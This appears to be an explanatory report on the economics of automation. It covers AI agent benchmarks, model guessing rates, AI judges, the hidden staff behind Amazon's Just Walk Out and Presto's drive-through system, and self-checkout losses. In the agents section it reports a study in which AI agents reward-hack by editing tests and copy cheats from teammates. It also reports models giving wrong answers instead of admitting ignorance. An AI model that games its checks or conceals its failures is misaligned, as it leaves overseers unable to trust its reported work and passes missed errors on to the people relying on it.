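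Agents do better on ordinary office routines, though their scores depend on how testers count success. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis tested agents on 657 workflows in simulated business software, covering areas such as finance, personnel and sales. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5 per cent with credit for each objective it met, but completed only 41.6 per cent of the workflows in full without breaking a rule. The first figure is useful to a company whose staff finish whatever the agent leaves undone, but only the second matters to one that wants to leave the agent alone. Breaking a rule reduced a workflow's score to zero. This is unusual, as *ShellBench* (2026) compares seven sets of professional tasks and only the one this test is based on includes a safety component.

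*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) tests AI agents on more than 1,000 professional tasks that over 250 experts helped to write. At its launch in June, the average agent fully passed fewer than 1 per cent of the hardest tasks. A leaderboard from the data company Snorkel AI now gives Claude Opus 5.5 a pass rate of 38.2 per cent. The two figures may not cover the same tasks, so the difference between them is not a reliable measure of progress.

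An agent could get a perfect score on such tests and still be unable to do a whole profession. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas in a real job, working out what the client wants is often the hard part. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out every project that needs direct contact with clients, including customer service, so the banking tasks are a better guide for a company that wants agents to deal with the public.

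### Agents that guess

When an agent fails, it either escalates the job to a person or makes an error that people miss. Missed errors are usually worse, and the more often an agent guesses when it doesn't know, the more of its failures end that way.

Artificial Analysis tests models' factual knowledge with AA-Omniscience, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, as a share of the questions it did not answer correctly. In November 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported a share of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models on sale, at its highest effort setting. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis had found 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

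The invoice office example can illustrate how such a difference would affect clerks' hours. Without software, the clerks needed 100 hours a week. This example uses the first set of times for escalations, checks and repairs, and assumes that the software cannot handle 200 of the 1,000 invoices.

| Share of the 200 on which the software guesses | Escalated invoices | Wrong payments | Clerks' hours a week before upkeep |
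|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 192 | 8 | 67.5 |
| 11% | 178 | 22 | 74.7 |
| 59% | 82 | 118 | 124.3 |

With these numbers, the software stops saving time once it guesses on more than about 35 per cent of the invoices it cannot handle. The third office would also look the most automated to its managers, because it has the fewest escalations.

The test scores do not translate directly into office errors, because a model that answers from memory has nothing to consult, while an agent in an office can look up the order. How much a model knows also matters, as well as how often it guesses. If the software that guesses 59 per cent of the time failed on only 100 invoices instead of 200, the clerks would need 70.5 hours, nearly as few as in the first row. A capable model that guesses often can therefore require less clerk time than a cautious but weaker one. But it would still make 59 wrong payments a week,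 compared with eight for the cautious model.

Many benchmarks don't reward agents for stopping when they can't do a task. On the Remote Labor Index, an agent that admitted it could not draw a floor plan would score the same as one that drew it badly, so training agents to stop would not help a developer get a higher score. Some agents also struggle to change course when the evidence calls for it. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) includes 18 analytical "divert" tasks, in which the agent should change course rather than go ahead or stop. Of 13 agents, 11 did not get any of these tasks right on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on two.

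In DGF-Bench, a trivial mistake by DeepSeek's model caused a silent error. When it had to submit a decision, it sent a placeholder that read as an approval, though the project should have been refused because two networks used the same addresses. Canale's remedy is to make the surrounding software return a failure whenever a review ends without a proper decision. This turns a missed error into an escalation without requiring a better model.

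### Agents checking agents

If checking takes up so much human time, another agent could do it. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and a second agent catches 80 per cent of its mistakes, which the first agent then corrects. The error rate per step falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and the success rate on a ten-step job rises from 60 to 90 per cent. If the checker catches only 30 per cent of the mistakes, because it tends to miss the same ones the first agent missed, the success rate is 70 per cent.

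Some evidence suggests that having a second agent check the work helps. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety had one agent do each project and another criticise the result as a demanding client would. The first agent revised its work until the critic accepted it or the money ran out. The testers report that this improved the results but do not say by how much. They found that agents working alone overrate their own output.

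The same testers also tried replacing their human judges with an AI judge, but it accepted far too many projects from newer models. They had tuned it on older models, where it agreed with people that about 3 per cent of projects were acceptable. It accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, where people accepted 6.25 per cent, and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, where people accepted 8.33 per cent. Even if it passed every project that people passed, people rejected at least 56 per cent of the Opus 4.8 projects it approved and 65 per cent of the GPT-5.5 projects. A company that used it to decide what to send to clients would have sent mostly bad work.

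An AI judge tends to be weak at the same tasks as the AI agent it evaluates. In one architectural project, GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator. The picture was supposed to come from the project's 3D model, which was crude. Anyone who opened the model would have seen this, but an AI judge might not, because opening and operating design software is among the things current agents do worst.

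Liu and colleagues had more success with an AI judge, which agreed with human experts on 446 of 478 decisions (93 per cent). It checked a list of specific requirements, such as whether two files gave the same figure, and did not have to decide whether a client would be happy. The comparison covered only three projects by one agent, but it suggests that an AI checker is more useful when people have already done the work of writing down what to check.

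AI agents that work together can also pick up cheating from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Reward hacking means passing a task's test without doing the task, for example by editing the test. Among agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone, 94 per cent cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. They were almost as likely to copy the cheat when it was rejected. The cheating also carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

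This undermines the arithmetic above, which assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent of the worker's. Ten agents that share a message board may behave more like one agent than ten independent ones. A company can guard against this by showing the checker only the finished work and not the workers' conversations. It also makes sense to leave as much of the checking as possible to ordinary software, such as a program that compares a payment with the order, because the agents' behavior doesn't influence it.

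### Longer tasks and falling costs

All of these scores go out of date within months. METR, which independently tests AI models, measures progress by the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon was about one hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR put it at up to 27 hours for models on sale and found that it doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*).

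Most companies need an agent to succeed more than half the time. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each hour of a task (the continuous version of *p*<sup>*n*</sup>), a 27-hour horizon at 50 per cent success means 90 per cent success on tasks of about four hours and 99 per cent on tasks of about 24 minutes. For agents to complete today's 27-hour tasks with 99 per cent success, the horizon would have to double six more times, which would take about 22 months at METR's pace. These estimates are rough because real agents do not fail at a steady rate. *Beyond pass@1* adds that a horizon based on one average cannot distinguish an agent that is mediocre every time from one that alternates between complete success and disaster.

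METR's tasks are also largely software tasks, and a computer can check the answers to many of them. On the Remote Labor Index, the time a job takes a person was a poor predictor of how hard it was for agents. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. The horizon is therefore good evidence that agents are improving fast, but it doesn't reliably show when they will be able to do a particular office job.

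Costs are falling just as quickly. The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an acceptable freelance project that might have cost $950 in July 2026 would cost about $73 a year later. The newest models often cost more than the ones they replace, so a company that always buys the best model will not get the full saving, but it may get the work done faster. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model scored higher than its predecessor on a set of long computer tasks and took about 40 minutes on each instead of 75.

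Cheap computing also makes it practical to run a task several times and compare the results. A company can accept the answer if three runs agree and send the case to a person if they differ. Disagreement is a useful warning, but comparing runs won't catch a mistake that the agent makes every time.

Better models reduce the work left to people mainly by cutting the number of escalated cases and missed errors. Suppose the invoice software becomes ten times better, so that it escalates 20 invoices a week instead of 200 and makes mistakes on 0.3 per cent of the rest instead of 3 per cent. Clerks' time, excluding upkeep, falls from 81 hours a week to about 24. They spend 5 of those hours on escalations, about 2 on repairs and more than 16 on checks. Checking takes more time in total than before because the software completes more invoices.

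The office will then want to check less, and it probably should. But at three mistakes a week, a clerk who checks every invoice spends more than five hours for each mistake found, and one who checks a tenth of them will find a mistake about once every three weeks. At that level of checking, the office could take months to notice that the error rate had doubled. The error rate gets harder to measure as mistakes become rarer, so checking time falls only as fast as the company is willing to trust the machine's unchecked work.

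The time for each escalation may not fall, since the 20 invoices left will probably be the hardest and the clerks will be more out of practice. Upkeep could even grow, because each new model may fail on different cases from the old one. A company that changes models three times a year has to repeat its tests each time, and its records of past mistakes are less useful for predicting the next ones.

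## Work passed to customers and to remote staff

The invoice office can count the hours its clerks spend on checks and repairs because it pays them. When a company leaves such work to unpaid customers, or to staff abroad whom nobody in the shop sees, the machine appears to save more labour than it does.

### Shoppers as cashiers

Self-checkout mostly moves the cashier's work to the shopper, who finds the barcodes, scans the goods, weighs the loose vegetables and packs the bag. The staffed till already read the prices and added up the bill, so the new machine automates little except taking the money.

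Shoppers typically scan more slowly than experienced staff and make more mistakes, according to TechSpot's *Retailers are pulling back from self-checkout after years of theft* (2026), which gives no timings. In 1987 Donald Dufek, a vice-president of the American grocery chain Kroger, told a newspaper that self-checkout took shoppers longer but seemed faster to them because they were doing the scanning. This is one executive's remark, but it is plausible because time usually seems to pass faster when people are busy.

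A shop's own records can also make self-checkout look faster than it is. In *Pseudo-Automation* (2024), a study of frontline shop work, cashiers describe shoppers taking small, easy purchases to the machines and leaving the rest to the staffed tills. Suppose a cashier takes 3 seconds an item, a shopper takes 7, and payment takes 30 seconds either way. If the average basket has 10 items at the machines and 30 at the staffed tills, the records show 100 seconds per shopper at the machines and 120 at the tills, even though a cashier would have finished the 10-item basket in 60 seconds. The cashiers also said that the staffed tills had become more physically demanding.

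How much shoppers gain or lose depends mainly on the queue. The table shows a 30-item basket at the same invented speeds, with one attendant for six busy self-checkouts.

| Minutes per shopper | Staff time | Shopper's time at the till | Shopper's time in the queue | Total human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffed till | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Self-checkout, same queue | 0.7 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
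| Self-checkout, shorter queue | 0.7 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.7 |

Staff time falls by two-thirds in both self-checkout rows. If queueing time stays the same, total human time rises. If queueing time falls by two minutes, the shopper spends five minutes with or without self-checkout, and the shop gets all of the time saved.

Six machines serve three times as many of these shoppers per minute as one cashier, so queues should shrink unless the shop also closes staffed tills. One cashier in *Pseudo-Automation* said more people used self-checkout because the shop had far fewer cashiers. *The cost of convenience* (Ulrich, 2026) reports a Canadian union's complaint that some companies deliberately understaff their tills to make self-checkout seem normal. The union has an interest in the matter, but heavy use of the machines is still weak evidence that shoppers prefer them.

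Some shoppers prefer self-checkout for reasons other than speed. ConsumerAffairs' *Shoppers prefer self-checkout for embarrassing items, study finds* describes sales data from 51 stores in which self-checkout handled 19 per cent of purchases at busy times but 42 per cent of condoms and 43 per cent of pregnancy tests.

Other customers notice that they are working. Drexel University's *Does Self-Checkout Impact Grocery Store Loyalty?* covers five studies by Huang and Nusrat, three of which asked people to imagine a shopping trip. The Jerusalem Post reports that self-checkout lowered loyalty to the store, especially for baskets of more than 15 items, and that the effort of scanning and bagging helped explain why. Shoppers who saw the effort as rewarding were as loyal as those served by a cashier.

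### So-so automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it is just good enough for a firm to replace workers with it but raises productivity only slightly. The standard example is self-checkout, which Acemoglu described to MIT News as "a labor-shifting device, rather than a productivity-increasing device".

Suppose a cashier costs a shop $1.00 per basket and a machine costs 95 cents, including its attendant. If the shop installs the machine, the cashier loses the work, but the 5-cent saving is too small to cut prices noticeably, so shoppers buy about as much as before and create no new work in the shop. If the machine cost 30 cents instead, competition could push the shop to pass the 70-cent saving on to shoppers, whose extra spending would create work there or elsewhere. The cashier's loss is the same in both cases, but the saving that might make up for it is 14 times as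 large in the second. By Oks's figures for Citibank, a cash machine transaction cost three-quarters less than one with a teller, so the cash machine was well beyond so-so automation.

An MIT task force quoted by Brookings thinks self-checkout probably raises productivity somewhat, since firms would otherwise presumably have kept their cashiers. But a firm decides based on the costs it pays, and shoppers' time costs it nothing unless they go elsewhere. In the second row of the table, a productivity measure that counts only paid hours would show output per hour tripling, even though staff and shoppers together spend longer on each basket.

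Acemoglu has gone further, telling MIT Sloan that so-so technologies are "not really improving productivity or reducing costs". The claim about costs is hard to accept as a general rule. A firm may misjudge a machine, as Tesla did when it tried to fully automate its California assembly plant, but thousands of shops would not keep paying for tills that saved them nothing.

Confirming that self-checkout is so-so would require comparing similar shops before and after they installed it. The comparison would have to cover the full cost per basket, including attendants, repairs and losses, and the shopper's time from joining the queue to leaving the shop. It should also track prices and staffing, because a large saving ought to reach customers or pay for other work. Self-checkout would be so-so if costs barely fell and shoppers waited as long as before. Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of wages attributes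 50 to 70 per cent of the change in inequality between groups of American workers from 1980 to 2016 to automation, but it uses data on 49 whole industries, so it cannot isolate the effect of self-checkout.

A small rise in expenses can also be enough reason to remove a so-so machine. If it saves 5 cents a basket, an extra 6 cents per basket in theft or repairs makes it lose money.

### Amazon's reviewers

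Amazon's Just Walk Out system was meant to spare both cashiers and shoppers the scanning. Shoppers identified themselves at the entrance with an app, a bank card or a palm, took what they wanted and left. Amazon explains that the system links the payment method to a temporary numeric code and tracks that code around the shop. When cameras and weight sensors detect a hand taking a product from a shelf, software adds it to that shopper's virtual basket. The code disappears when the shopper leaves. The receipt could take hours to arrive, according to Retail Insight Network's *Just Walk Out is a dud, but Amazon is persevering* (2024).

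In May 2023, Theo Wayt reported in The Information that over 1,000 people in India were working on Amazon's Just Walk Out checkout system in mid-2022, labeling footage to train it and double-checking some transactions. He reported about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, compared with an internal target of 20 to 50. Amazon disputed the numbers but acknowledged both kinds of work.

Few people noticed the remote staff behind Amazon's Just Walk Out checkout system until April 2024, when Amazon said it was removing the system from its American grocery shops. A claim then spread online that a thousand people in India watched shoppers live and rang up their goods. In October 2026, TechSpot still reported that Amazon had admitted passing the work to remote cashiers. Amazon has denied this, and says its staff do not watch live video to generate receipts.

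The fullest account of the reviewers' work comes from Del Rey's (2024) interview with the Amazon vice-president Dilip Kumar, *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*. Reviewers labelled footage to train the software. They also checked a sample of purchases before the receipt went out, mainly those where the software's confidence was low. Kumar called this a very small percentage but would not give a figure. He thought 700 in 1,000 sounded high, but said that Amazon had tagged a significant portion of the early transactions in its large shops after the purchases, for training.

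So some of the staff in India helped decide what shoppers paid for, but no public evidence shows they did this for most sales. Wayt's figure counts reviews, and one complicated visit might have needed several. It may also include reviews done for training as well as for checking. If each review took three minutes, which is a guess, 700 reviews per 1,000 sales would come to 2.1 minutes a sale, slightly more than the cashier in the table spent on a 30-item basket. Meeting the target would have cut that to between 4 and 9 seconds.

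Amazon removed Just Walk Out from 28 Fresh shops and two Whole Foods shops in the United States. Kumar explained that shoppers on a big weekly trip wanted to see a running total, and that the system costs more in larger shops. Amazon also planned to change its layouts and product ranges, which would have required significant retraining. Axios' *Amazon's no-checkout flop shows AI's limits* (2024) cites outside experts who thought the system was not improving fast enough to be cost-effective.

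The replacement was the Dash Cart, a trolley with a screen and sensors. Customers scan and weigh their goods as they shop, so they do the cashier's work that software and its reviewers had taken over.

By January 2026 Amazon had decided to close its Fresh shops and its 14 remaining Go convenience shops, where it had developed Just Walk Out, but it kept selling the system to others. More than 140 outside locations had it in April 2024, and Amazon says more than 360 in five countries have it now. Amazon also uses it in the breakrooms of over 40 of its warehouses. VendingMarketWatch's *Evergreen Refreshments adds autonomous retail to Washington college campus* (2026) describes an installation from September. The system suits stadiums, airports and hospitals, where customers are in a hurry and buy few items. Lumen Field in Seattle reported 85 per cent more transactions per game after opening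 its first shop with the system. That gain is far from so-so, because sales lost to a half-time queue are not made up later.

### Presto's order-takers

Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at fast-food drive-throughs. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, it claimed that the system eliminated human order taking. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, contradicts this claim.

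In the original version of Presto's own technology, software turned the customer's speech into text. Agents in places such as the Philippines or India read the text and entered every order, and software read the confirmation back to the customer. A more advanced version, on trial from June 2023, could complete some orders without an agent, but agents still entered about 70 per cent of orders.

Presto reported that more than 95 per cent of orders needed no intervention, but it counted only interventions by restaurant staff. One executive warned colleagues in January 2023 that the AI was "doing NONE of the work". Presto had also published high rates from its largest customer without adequately disclosing that another company's technology had produced them.

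After Presto learned that the regulator was investigating, it corrected its earlier statements in stages. In October 2023 it disclosed that off-site agents entered and corrected orders. In November it said that over 70 per cent of orders needed an agent. In December it said that this figure applied only to the few restaurants trying the newest version. At most of the other restaurants, every order needed an agent. Even when off-site help was not counted, an average of only 85 per cent of orders needed no help.

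The SEC found in January 2025 that Presto had misled investors and ordered it not to break the rules again. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. The settlement involved no payment, and the SEC took the company's poor finances into account (Perera, 2025, *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product*). Nasdaq had suspended trading in Presto's shares the previous August.

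A restaurant could still have gained from the arrangement. If it gets 20 one-minute orders an hour, its order-taker spends a third of the time on them. Two such restaurants could share one remote agent, who would still have 20 free minutes an hour. But the saving comes from sharing the agent, which would have needed only a telephone line.

### What forecasters miss

The hours identity gives the right figure for human time per sale in a cashierless shop only if it includes the reviewer in India and the shopper at the scanner. A visitor who sees no cashier may assume that this time is close to zero. Employment figures don't provide either number, because they omit shoppers' time and count the reviewer as a worker in another country, probably in another industry. If wages there are low enough, the company can save money without saving any hours, and a forecaster who uses its savings to measure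 what the machine can do will expect too much of it.

Using remote staff does not always involve that much hidden work. Waymo's remote staff spend less than two minutes on a ride that would take a driver half an hour.

A trial also doesn't show how costs will grow. Ten reviewers for one shop look like a research expense, but 1,000 shops that each needed ten would employ 10,000 people. The growth depends on whether people label data once for many shops or keep reviewing a share of all sales. The next table uses three invented numbers: 250,000 sales per shop in the first year, 5,000 hours of labelling to teach the system a new layout, and three minutes for each review.

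| Human minutes per sale | One shop | 100 shops |
|---|---|---|
| Identical shops, 50 reviews per 1,000 sales | 1.35 | 0.16 |
| Every shop needs its own labelling, 50 reviews per 1,000 sales | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Identical shops, 700 reviews per 1,000 sales | 3.30 | 2.11 |

The first two rows are the same for one shop, so a trial in a single shop could not show whether a system will need almost no labour or will always need a good deal.

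### Is it only a training phase?

Many people in the industry regard the controversy over hidden workers as a misunderstanding. Retail Insight Network points out that AI companies generally rely on people to label their data, and Amazon says its own staff do this work. In Forrester's *No, Amazon Isn’t Killing Just Walk Out*, Jon Jenkins, an executive on the Just Walk Out team, says that small shops with largely identical shelf plans needed little or no human intervention, and that new formats sometimes needed manual work at launch but no significant amount over time. If he is right, the labour belongs in the first row of the table and will shrink as the system spreads.

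For Amazon's small shops, this is probably true. Amazon more than doubled the number of locations in under two years, which it is unlikely to have done if each sale still took minutes of review, although high margins at stadiums and airports could pay for some review. In the large grocery shops, layouts and ranges kept changing and the training never finished, which is closer to the second row. Amazon has not published review rates for either kind of shop, so both judgements rest on its actions. Some checking will remain however good the software gets because, as Kumar said, the system cannot audit its own output.

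Presto's record gives the training view much less support. Its original version was not designed to process an order without a person, and agents were still entering every order 15 months after launch. The rate of human involvement fell from 100 to 70 per cent with a new version, then stopped falling. In February 2024 Presto reported that even its most advanced system needed people at least 70 per cent of the time. Restaurant Dive reports that the company later began testing a version with no off-site staff, which would need a restaurant worker's help only when it could not complete an order. Presto did not respond when asked how it had made this possible, and within months its shares had stopped trading on Nasdaq.

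The 70 per cent figure is a poor guide to what voice systems can do now. In Sierra's tests, the best score for voice agents more than doubled between August 2025 and April 2026. A restaurant chain choosing such a system today still needs to ask how many orders involve a person, whether on site or remote.

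## Self-checkout: losses, theft and partial withdrawal

A shop with self-checkout relies on customers to record what they owe, and some make mistakes or cheat. This increases shrink, the stock a retailer loses to theft, mistakes or damage, usually given as a share of sales. The extra shrink can cost more than the machines save in wages, and retailers give it as one of their main reasons for removing the machines.

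### How goods leave without payment

The simplest loss is a missed scan. A shopper passes an item over the scanner with the barcode hidden, or puts it straight into a bag, and the machine doesn't charge for it. This may be theft, but a creased barcode or distraction can also cause it.

Loose fruit and vegetables usually have no barcode, so shoppers weigh them and pick a name from a menu. A shopper who picks "carrots" for a kilo of grapes pays the carrot price. Swapping barcodes takes more planning, because the shopper has to get a cheaper product's barcode and scan it in place of the real one.

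In a walkaway, a shopper scans the goods, starts to pay and leaves before the payment has gone through. ECR Retail Loss's *Tackling the Self-Checkout “Walkaway” Problem*, a survey of 18 retailers, explains that some of these shoppers are stealing, while others tap a card, miss the message that the bank has declined it and go home thinking they have paid. Both look to staff and other customers as if they have paid.

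Some scanning mistakes cause losses only after the sale. Suppose a shopper buys three tins of chicken cat food and three of beef, and scans one chicken tin six times to save effort. The shop gets the right money, but its records show three chicken tins too few and three beef tins too many. It reorders chicken, runs out of beef and loses sales. Santiago Gallino told Knowledge at Wharton that such errors make it hard for a shop to know what it has and what to reorder.

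### The cashier as a check and a deterrent

A cashier handles every item, so an unscanned one has to get past somebody whose job is to scan it. An attendant overseeing six machines sees only a small part of what happens at each. Most supervisors in the survey described earlier also put helping shoppers ahead of preventing abuse.

A cashier's presence also discourages theft. ECR Retail Loss' *Self-Checkout in Retail* (2018) lists four things a would-be thief considers: the chance of getting caught, how easy the theft is, the gain and the consequences. Self-checkout makes theft easier and capture less likely. It also reduces the likely punishment, because anybody can claim to have made a mistake. Shops often train attendants to accept that excuse. If a shopper has scanned three of ten yoghurts, the attendant offers to help with the ones that "don't seem to have scanned properly". Attendants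 avoid accusing honest customers this way, but they also let thieves off.

Matt Hopkins, a criminologist at the University of Leicester, told The Hoot Leeds that self-checkout machines create opportunities for people who otherwise "wouldn't even think about shoplifting". Dremin, who writes a retail newsletter, lists common excuses for this kind of theft, including that the shop is rich, that its prices are unfair, and that customers who do the cashier's work for free are owed a discount.

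According to CSP Daily News, the checkout company Grabango found theft or error in 6.7 per cent of self-checkout purchases where the shopper paid for part of the goods, against 0.32 per cent with a cashier. Losses came to 3.5 per cent of sales at self-checkout and 0.21 per cent with cashiers. Grabango, which closed in 2024, sold a system meant to replace both, and its figure for self-checkout losses is about eight times what retailers' own studies have measured, so it is probably too high as a general estimate. Even so, losses are clearly higher at self-checkout than with cashiers.

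Cashiers also cause losses, for instance by letting a friend's goods through unscanned. Nobody has measured how much of this self-checkout prevents, so every estimate of the extra shrink leaves it out.

### Measuring the loss

Retailers were slow to find out what self-checkout cost them. In *Self-Scan Checkouts and Retail Loss*, Beck (2011) concluded from retailers' case studies and an employee survey that the machines had little effect on shrink, though he thought they needed closer attention.

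One reason is the way shops measure shrink. They subtract what they have sold from what they have bought, compare the result with a count of what is left on the shelves, often made once a year, and call the difference shrink. A shop that comes up €30,000 short in January can't tell whether the goods went unpaid through a self-checkout in March or out of the back door in November. One manager told ECR Retail Loss that everybody knew self-checkout had a cost, but because nobody had measured it, the operations team could dismiss the number.

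The 2018 study was an attempt to supply the missing figure, using data from 13 retailers. At three grocery chains, shrink was 33 to 147 per cent higher in shops with the machines than in shops without them. At one of these chains, the difference was 52 per cent where the machines checked the weight of each item and 147 per cent where they did not, although only 32 shops had machines without scales. A non-grocery retailer that put no more than four machines in a shop and had staff watch them closely recorded a difference of 8 per cent.

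These comparisons may exaggerate the effect, because chains tend to install machines in their busiest shops, where theft may already have been higher. The study also compared shops that all had machines but used them to different degrees. Shops that put 55 to 60 per cent of purchases through the machines lost 21 basis points (0.21 per cent of total sales) more than shops in the low thirties, or about 0.8 basis points for each extra percentage point of use. Comparing shops in the low forties with those in the high forties gives about 0.5.

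Hopkins's much larger study for ECR Retail Loss, published in June 2026, covers 39 retailers with combined sales of €1 trillion, in countries including Britain, Germany, Australia and the United States. The University of Leicester reports that 54 per cent of purchases in shops with self-checkout went through it. Losses rose by an average of 22 per cent in the first year after installation. Kiosk Marketplace's *Self-checkout's shrink problem persists, report says* (2026) reports that losses were also 33 per cent higher in shops with machines than in comparable shops without them, and that results varied widely by retailer, type of shop and customers.

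The 22 per cent figure is less likely to reflect a difference between good and bad locations, because it comes from tracking the same shops over time. But it would include any general rise in shoplifting during those years. The two methods give similar answers, which is good evidence that the machines raise shrink, by roughly a quarter or a third.

### Whether losses have risen since 2018

The trade press disagreed about Hopkins's findings. The Grocer reported that self-checkout losses had increased since 2018 as a share of total sales. Convenience Store reported that total losses were no higher than in 2018, and took this as a sign that the industry was learning to manage the machines.

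Both reports can be right, because one concerns losses at the machines and the other can be read as covering all losses in the shop. Dremin's account of the study includes figures that show how both can be right.

| | 2018 | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Self-checkout loss as a share of self-checkout sales | 0.44% | 0.46% |
| Self-checkout loss as a share of all the shop's sales | 0.12% | 0.28% |
| Self-checkout loss as a share of all the shop's losses | Under 10% | 28.5% |

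Shops lose about as much per €100 that goes through self-checkout machines as they did in 2018, but far more money now goes through the machines, so they account for a larger share of total losses. Dividing the second row by the third gives total losses of at least 1.2 per cent of sales in 2018 and about 1.0 per cent in the later study. Total losses may therefore not have risen, even though losses at the machines did.

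The size of the increase is less certain. Machines handle 41 per cent of sales in these shops, according to Neerman (2026), in *[Study] Self-checkout registers lead to significantly higher shrinkage*, and 0.46 per cent of 41 per cent is 0.19 per cent, not 0.28. The increase since 2018 could therefore be anything from a half to rather more than a doubling. The two studies also drew on different retailers. Either way, the loss per euro at the machines has not fallen, so the figures give little support to the idea that shops have become better at running self-checkout.

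### Theft or mistakes

Retailers in Hopkins's study estimated that theft accounts for anywhere from 6 to 80 per cent of these losses. The range is so wide because a camera can show that an item wasn't scanned but not why. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *ECR Retail Loss report offers insights into realities of managing self-checkout* (2022) reports that shop-floor supervisors, asked the same question for the 2022 survey, blamed malicious customers for 51 per cent on average.

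Whether losses come mainly from mistakes or theft affects what a shop should do. Clearer screens and better barcodes reduce mistakes but don't stop shoppers who intend to steal, while guards and gates annoy honest shoppers. Colin Peacock, who coordinates ECR Retail Loss's work, says most of the loss comes from "ordinary people making everyday mistakes". His claim looks overconfident, since retailers' estimates of that share range from 6% to 80%.

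Some of the best evidence on theft comes from shops that lend customers a handheld scanner to use as they walk round. Staff recheck some of the baskets, and in the 2018 data 77 per cent of the wrongly scanned items had not been scanned at all. The other 23 per cent had been scanned twice, which nobody does on purpose because it means paying too much. If honest shoppers miss an item at least as often as they scan one twice, at least 23 of every 77 missed items were honest mistakes, and theft explains at most the other 54, or about 70 per cent of missed items. The true share is probably lower, because it is easier to miss an item than to scan it twice and because rechecks are more likely to overlook a double scan than a missed item.

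The list of missed goods also suggests that many of the missed scans were accidents. Shoppers most often failed to scan reusable carrier bags, followed by loose bananas and semi-skimmed milk. The top item by value was a 20-pack of Budweiser, and the retailer suspected that its packaging carried more than one barcode and confused people. But beer, wine, spirits and meat made up 80 per cent of the 20 items with the highest losses by value, and theft would also produce that pattern.

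The value of walkaways, however, hints that most did not result from honest shoppers' cards failing. If they had, their average value should be closer to that of an ordinary basket, but walkaways average €88, while shoppers use the machines mainly for small purchases. This evidence is weak because large payments may fail more often than small ones, and shops may overlook small walkaways.

In a separate British survey by The Grocer, almost 40 per cent of shoppers had failed to scan at least one item, and 38 per cent had entered loose goods as a different item. These figures include anyone who has ever done this, so they are a poor measure of how often it happens.

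### What the losses cost in staff hours

The 2018 study offers a rule of thumb for comparing a shop's losses with its wages. For each 1 per cent of sales that goes through self-checkout, the shop should expect to lose another basis point of its total sales.

Under the rule, a shop that sells €20 million a year, half of it through the machines, would lose an extra 50 basis points of sales, or €100,000. At €15 an hour, that would pay for 6,667 hours of work a year, or about 18 hours a day. So if the machines save fewer than 18 staff hours a day, after subtracting the attendant's hours, the shop would be better off with cashiers.

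Hopkins's figures for missed scans imply a smaller loss. Missed scans occur in 1 to 4.8 per cent of purchases and cost €2.50 each, or 2.5 to 12 cents when averaged over all purchases. The rule implies a loss of 20 cents a purchase if the average purchase at the machines is €20, which would mean the shop has 500,000 such purchases a year.

Walkaways account for most of the gap. Retailers that measure them typically put them at 0.3 to 0.7 per cent of self-checkout sales, or 6 to 14 cents on a €20 purchase. Choosing the wrong product adds very little, since it happens in about 0.2 per cent of purchases and costs €1.50 each time.

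| | Cents per purchase | Euros a year |
|---|---|---|
| Missed scans | 2.5–12 | 12,500–60,000 |
| Wrong product chosen | 0.3 | 1,500 |
| Walkaways | 6–14 | 30,000–70,000 |
| Total | 9–26 | 44,000–131,500 |

The rule's €100,000 falls inside this range. At €88 each, the walkaways in the table amount to only one or two a day among nearly 1,400 purchases, so an attendant could easily miss them all. Swapped barcodes and goods left in the trolley would add to the losses, but no study has estimated by how much.

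The walkaway rate is the least reliable number in the table. Several of the 18 retailers admitted they had no reliable data. The retailers also estimated that walkaways make up 20 to 30 per cent of self-checkout losses. If that share and the walkaway rate were both right, total losses would be 1 to 3.5 per cent of self-checkout sales, well above the 0.46 per cent in Dremin's table.

The rule is also partly guesswork. At two companies that had turned off their weight checks, the researchers measured losses from missed scans at 0.44 per cent of self-checkout sales. They raised the estimate to 1 per cent to allow for losses they could not see, relying partly on interviews and experience.

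Hopkins found that shrink is 33 per cent higher in shops with self-checkout machines, which gives another estimate. The 2018 study put average grocery shrink at 0.67 per cent of sales, so a 33 per cent increase is 22 basis points. Machines handle 41 per cent of sales, so this is about half a basis point of extra shrink for each 1 per cent of sales they handle.

| Basis of the estimate | Loss a year | Equivalent staff hours a day |
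|---|---|---|
| Missed scans only, as measured in 2018 | €44,000 | 8 |
| Shrink 33% higher with machines | €54,000 | 10 |
| Rule of 1 basis point for each 1% of sales | €100,000 | 18 |
| Grabango's 3.5% of self-checkout sales | €350,000 | 64 |

The third row is a cautious figure for planning, and the second is probably closer to the average. If Grabango's estimate applied to most supermarkets, few could afford to keep the machines.

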